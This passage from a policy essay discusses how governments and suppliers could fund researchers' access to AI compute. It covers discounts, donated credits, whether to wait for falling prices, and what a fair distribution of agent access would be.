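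Academic discounts could cost suppliers little. If academics paid 20 cents per dollar of list price, they would still cover Anthropic's serving cost of about 15 cents, and a group with $25,000 could buy tokens worth $125,000 at list price. This works only if the company has spare chips. Research agents can often wait, so suppliers could offer the discount at night or whenever demand is low.

When suppliers give compute away, they influence who gets it and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic each tied their NAIRR credits to particular subjects. Amazon is giving ten climate start-ups up to $200,000 each in credits for its own cloud, according to IRCAI (2026), the research centre that runs the scheme with Amazon. The credits help the start-ups, but those that build their systems on Amazon's cloud may stay and later pay full price.

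A donor can also stop giving. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list shows the cloud contributions from Nvidia, Amazon and Google to NAIRR as paused.

NAIRR has one useful protection against suppliers' influence. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its private partners. But this does not help a researcher who wants to test OpenAI's claims about its own models, because that project needs OpenAI's credits. A public fund that paid list price for tokens from whichever company the researcher chose would solve this problem but cost taxpayers more.

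Pooling capacity from several suppliers is another way to avoid depending on one. A new company, National Compute, is building such a network and planned to donate $100 million of compute credits to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reports that the company's backers include chip makers and cloud providers. Researchers would have a choice of chips, but they could become dependent on the pool itself and unable to leave it.

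### Should governments wait for prices to fall?

Subsidies may look wasteful when the same job will be much cheaper next year. If prices fall by a factor of *f* a year, a government should pay now only if

value lost by waiting a year > cost now × (1 − 1/*f*)

If a researcher-year of agent use costs $150,000, waiting a year would save about $138,000 at a 13-fold price fall and $62,000 at a 1.7-fold fall, the fastest and slowest rates discussed earlier for whole tasks and posted prices. If the delay reduced the project's value by 10%, paying now would be worthwhile only for a project worth more than $1.4 million at the fast rate, or $620,000 at the slow one.

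Salmon reports an estimate, from a review the British government commissioned, that Britain's public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound spent. At that rate, $150,000 of compute would produce $900,000 of value, which would justify paying now only if prices fell slowly. Returns on future projects may also be lower. So the objection to paying now is a good one for work that can wait, such as a routine analysis of old records.

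Delay does much more harm when people's careers depend on the work. A doctoral student with three years of funding who waits one year loses a third of that time. If the project also loses a third of its value, it needs to be worth only about $415,000 at the fast rate to justify starting now, and the $900,000 project is worth more than twice that. Researchers who wait also miss a year of learning to direct and check agents, while the laboratories' staff keep practising. The argument for waiting would be just as strong next year, so a government that always followed it would never fund anything.

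Falling prices are a reason to buy tokens or rent chips each year rather than buy a supercomputer. The same annual budget buys more compute as prices fall, while a supercomputer falls behind newer machines. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Owning some chips can still make sense in case a foreign supplier cuts off access.

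### What would a fair distribution be?

How much a government should spend also depends on what people are entitled to. Societies accept that some people can afford much better lawyers than others. Sharp and colleagues ask whether unequal access to agents should be held to a stricter standard, because one person can run so many of them.

The case for equal access is strongest where agents compete. If a landlord can send a thousand agents into a dispute and a tenant has only one, the quality of the tenant's agent hardly matters. But equal shares would make large research jobs impossible. Dividing the Navier–Stokes job's 130 billion output tokens among a million researchers would give each of them 130,000, enough for perhaps one or two rounds of work by the agent that improved game-playing programs, and nobody would have the proof. An egalitarian could answer that people need an equal chance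 to win a large allocation, which an open competition can provide.

Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be priced out of the most powerful systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants many researchers to have access to systems one level below those, because to develop a new idea "you have to be in shooting distance" of the top.

This distance keeps changing, which makes a minimum hard to set. A minimum of a tenth of what the median OpenAI researcher uses would have cost $150 million a year for 10,000 academics at the August rate and $600 million at the October rate. If a government tied the minimum to the frontier, its budget would depend on how much compute the laboratories use, but a fixed sum might soon be too small to matter.

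A third view is that only the results need sharing. Most people will never run a research agent, but they can benefit from a new drug or a published proof. Governments could require publication, limit patents or tax the profits, and leave the compute with whoever uses it best. The main objection is that the owners would still choose the questions. Patients with a disease that no company studies would gain nothing from a right to share in companies' discoveries. People who depend on shared results also have little power if the owners stop sharing. Irwin and colleagues see a similar danger in states funded by oil revenue, where governments have less reason to respond to citizens because they do not need citizens' labour.

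For research, a sufficient minimum of compute seems the best starting point, with open competition for a few very large jobs and a duty to publish the results. That would give most good ideas a first test without breaking up the projects that need thousands of agents. In a direct contest such as a lawsuit, a minimum protects people much less, and a court might have to limit both sides to the same number of agents.
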